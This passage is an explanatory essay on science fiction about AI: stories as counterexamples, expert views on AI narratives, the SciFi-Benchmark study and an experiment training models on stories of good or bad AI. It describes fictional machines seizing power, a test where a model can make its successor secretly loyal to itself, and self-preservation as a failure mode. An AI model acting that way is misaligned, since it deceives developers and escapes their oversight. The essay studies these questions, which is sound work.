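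A story can still be a counterexample. Jack Williamson's humanoids make Underhill miserable by following their directive to guard people from harm. One consistent case like this, even an invented one, is enough to refute the claim that a machine with that directive could never make people miserable, because the claim covers every such machine. Philosophers often use invented cases this way.

A story can't show that the bad result it depicts is likely, because that would require a sample of real machines.

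Even as a counterexample, a story works only if its outcome follows from the set-up without the author's intervention. The humanoids' ban on tools does follow, since a reader who knows how they rank safety and obedience can predict it. Landru's explosion does not, and neither does the Martians' appearance in the *Colossus* sequels.

These thought experiments are also hard to apply to current AI because Williamson and Jones imagined machines that follow a short written directive, whereas a machine learning system gets most of its behaviour from examples. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an essay on short fiction from the previous decade, finds that authors were oddly slow to write about this. It also stresses that people make decisions and assumptions at every stage of building a model, and when they market and regulate it. In this respect, real systems are more like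 the computer in *Paranoia*, which has many programmers, than Jones's computer, which is sealed in a mountain and has one purpose.

Stories can also make people notice a question. Forster asked in 1909 who would still understand a system after several generations of relying on it, which is a good question even if his answer is wrong. Yudkowsky would reply that the next person to consider it will remember Forster's buttons and armchair and look no further. Both happen, and which one happens probably depends on how many stories a person knows. Someone who knows only *Colossus* will ask about the off switch, while someone who has also read Levin will ask who is already using the computer. People who read no science fiction have a similar problem, because they may just assume that the future will be like the present with better technology.

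### Societies that already work like machines

These stories may be more about society than about computers. In *Machine Visions*, Slocombe (2020) argues that fictional AI, particularly AI without a humanlike body, fits an older idea of society as a machine. He traces that idea from Thomas Carlyle's essay "Signs of the Times" (1829) to current arguments about surveillance. His main examples are "The Machine Stops", "The Evitable Conflict", *Person of Interest* and Paul W. Fairman's novel *I, The Machine* (1968). He connects all four with the fear of losing one's independence and individuality in a society organised like a machine.

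The dates support this reading. Forster can't have been describing electronic computers in 1909, but he knew about offices, timetables and committees that promise to investigate problems. Wiener also counted bureaus and armies as machines.

If Slocombe is right, Yudkowsky's objection is weaker. Writers have to guess what a superintelligence would be like, but they have probably dealt with a bureaucracy. Gordon Dickson needed only the experience of an irritating bill, not special insight into computers, to anticipate Robodebt in "Computers Don't Argue".

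The reading works less well for Colossus. Like the Cold War readings of *Star Trek*, it makes the computer stand for something human, and human organisations depend on people who can leak documents, go on strike or refuse an order. Colossus needs only a few technicians and soon has them at gunpoint. Experience of bureaucracy is a poor guide to what happens when a government hardly needs anyone's cooperation.

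*AI Narratives*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence collection that contains Slocombe's chapter, also includes "Artificial Intelligence and the Sovereign-Governance Game" by Sarah Dillon and Michael Dillon. The chapter's title joins sovereignty, the right to make the final decision, with governance, the daily work of running a society, and the two are worth keeping apart. In *This Perfect Day*, UniComp governs but Wei is sovereign. The voters in Nayler's novel kept sovereignty and gave an AI the work of governing.

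Reviews in History notes that the collection's editors limited it to the English-speaking West. This limit matters because Olof Johannesson's Swedish fictional history, in which computers take over by doing chores, has no close match among the famous English-language films.

### What researchers know about the stories' influence

A story can change what people do about machines even if it is poor evidence about them. Researchers have studied this for about a decade, mostly by asking experts.

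The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre brought together more than 150 people in four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018. Participants thought popular stories made AI too human in shape and too extreme in its effects, and that too narrow a group of people wrote them. One researcher had analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that films about AI often deal with control or the loss of it. Participants feared that talk of killer robots would distract the public from biased software and lead governments to regulate the wrong things.

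A few participants argued, on the other side, that frightening stories about nuclear power had done some good because they pushed engineers to make safety part of their everyday work. If so, a film like *Colossus* might be useful even to people who find its plot absurd.

These findings are now partly out of date. The Royal Society complained that many stories dealt with matters "decades if not centuries away". That view was common in 2018, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore the stories now that AI writes most of the code at a leading AI company. The report, which was a write-up of discussions, also gives sensible reasons to think that stories influence policy, but it doesn't measure how much.

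For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about which stories about AI were common and which were missing. *The Terminator* came up most often, followed by HAL. The scholars thought that popular accounts alternate between presenting AI as a threat and as a miracle cure, and one spoke of a "story crisis". They wanted more stories about ordinary uses, such as gardening, caring for old people and getting deliveries to the right place, and a wider range of people to tell these stories.

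Many of the scholars were also confident that superintelligence belonged in fiction. More than two years before ChatGPT was released, one called the idea that AI could substitute for people "absolute nonsense". An expert who calls a story unrealistic is comparing it with current technology, and that comparison can go out of date faster than the story does. Chubb and colleagues note that they studied what experts believe about the stories, not the stories themselves. This matters because at least one of the supposedly missing kinds of story exists. An interviewee worried about officials who avoid responsibility by saying that the computer won't let them help, which is roughly the plot of Dickson's 1965 story.

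Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked at a different kind of story. They compared three manifestos:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, wants strict international limits and an off switch.
- The investor Marc Andreessen thinks technology can solve any material problem and treats regulation as an enemy.
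- The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that accounts like these present the future of AI as already settled and so leave governments with fewer options. This fits Andreessen best, because people who ask for an off switch must think somebody could use it, and the third group, according to the paper, thinks AI can be reshaped or rejected. The paper is a close reading of three texts, so it can show how such accounts might narrow a debate, but not that they changed any law. None of the three texts is fiction, although Andreessen dismisses cautious people by associating them with Frankenstein and the Terminator.

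Others claim that stories have more influence. Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* calls them "central drivers" of AI law across borders, but counts political comparisons, such as the one with Sputnik, and beliefs about what AI is as stories. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, thinks the stories Silicon Valley lives by probably owe most to English-language science fiction of the mid-twentieth century. The AI executives who admire Banks give this some support, though he wrote later. But showing that powerful people know a story doesn't show that they would have acted differently without it, and we have no history without *The Terminator*, for example, to compare with our own.

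### Comparing HAL with a language model

Researchers can do something closer to that with language models, which they can question thousands of times or train again on different text. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, began with the questions. They built their test like this:

1. They had a language model list works in which an AI or robot makes a good or bad decision. The list came to 824 films, series, novels and science books.
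2. The model recalled the important decisions in each work and described every situation in general terms, mostly without the characters' names.
3. It wrote down what the fictional machine did and added better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers.
4. Three people judged the 264 answers to 51 of the questions as desirable or undesirable. The main results use only the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

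The raters approved of only 21.2% of the decisions that the fictional machines made. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers, its judgments matched the raters' 79.4% of the time. The match was closer when the model was given a written list of rules, which the researchers call a constitution. The highest rate, 95.8%, came from a version of Asimov's Three Laws that the model had amended.

Sermanet and colleagues take the gap as a sign that current models are far better aligned with human values than the machines of science fiction. But the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of a fictional machine's actions that people approved of, and the second is how often a model's judgments of possible actions matched people's. A machine can recognize which actions people approve of and still take others. Jones's Colossus, for example, would probably have scored well on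 the second measure.

The selection effect could also explain the low score for fiction. The 51 questions came from only six works, including *R.U.R.*, *2001* and *The Terminator*, and a defence computer that checked its decisions with others would be an unlikely subject for a film. The model had also already learned these plots, although it sometimes reproduced them wrongly. It described Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, as launching its missiles to protect life on the planet, but in the film Skynet sees people as a threat to itself.

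The researchers go further and suggest that a very capable AI is unlikely to misunderstand its orders as badly as fictional machines do. They apply this to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. They may be right about misunderstanding, but the AI in the thought experiment understands what its makers meant and has no reason to care.

In the same project, a language model sorted 13,058 decisions from 783 works by what had gone wrong, a smaller result but a more useful one for reading the stories. The most common labels were misinterpreting a directive (14.8%), sacrificing some people for a larger total benefit (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%. The model assigned the labels from memory, so the exact figures aren't very reliable, but they suggest that fictional machines go wrong much more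 often as the humanoids or VIKI do than out of a wish to survive.

### Training models on stories about bad machines

Language models learn from text that includes novels, film plots and arguments about whether AI will kill everyone. A model trained on many accounts of treacherous AI might learn that this is how an AI behaves and then behave that way itself, even if those accounts are poor evidence about machines in general.

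Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, which is small by current standards. Each read about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The models differed in what they read about AI:

- The first read ordinary web text.
- The second read the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering references to characters like HAL.
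- The third read ordinary text plus invented documents in which an AI does the wrong thing. These made up about 1% of its reading.
- The fourth read ordinary text plus a similar quantity of documents in which an AI does the right thing.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of which was bad but useful to an AI with aims of its own. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model. The invented documents covered the situations in the first column below but not those in the second. The third column shows results for the first set after later training and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

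| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, new situations | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | More than 9% |
| Extra bad examples | 51% | 40% | Between 9% and 34% |
| Extra good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations that the documents had not described. It also lasted through the later training, in which all four models learned from the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse replies. After that training, a model that got the good examples only in the last 1% of its basic training did almost as well as one that got them throughout, making bad choices 15.2% of the time rather than 13.2%. The good examples also lowered scores on tests of general ability by two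 to four percentage points on average.

The bad examples had a much smaller effect, raising the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% in the situations they covered and leaving it unchanged in the new ones. After the later training, the model given bad examples did better than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to remove from a model trained on many examples of it. In some further tests, however, adding bad examples near the end of the basic training caused a lasting increase in bad choices.

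For comparison, a model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time. The model with extra bad examples was therefore close to guessing and had not begun to act like Colossus.

So the experiment is good evidence that the text about AI in a model's training data affects how it answers questions about AI, but it doesn't show that novels make models misbehave. The filter removed news, research papers and online arguments together with fiction, so any of them could have caused the difference between 45% and 31%. The invented documents were just as mixed, with lectures and textbook chapters alongside science fiction and film plots. They were also written to fit the test, with nearly 2,800 bad examples on average for each situation covered. The first stage of the third model's training included about 5 billion tokens of this material, roughly as much text as 38,000 novels, which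 is far more than the number of novels about ruling machines.

The test is also limited because the models only chose between two written actions, which is very different from running anything, and they were too weak for harder tests. The later training was simpler than what leading companies use, and the researchers could afford to train each model only once.

Still, the difference between the second and fourth models is large enough to matter in practice. Removing discussion of AI left the model with little information about what an AI should do when it has a chance to seize power or deceive someone. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers doing so, explains why it shouldn't and then does the right thing. If this also works in much larger models, a company worried about the influence of *Colossus* would do better to add many accounts of machines that could have taken over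 but chose not to than to remove the book from its training data.
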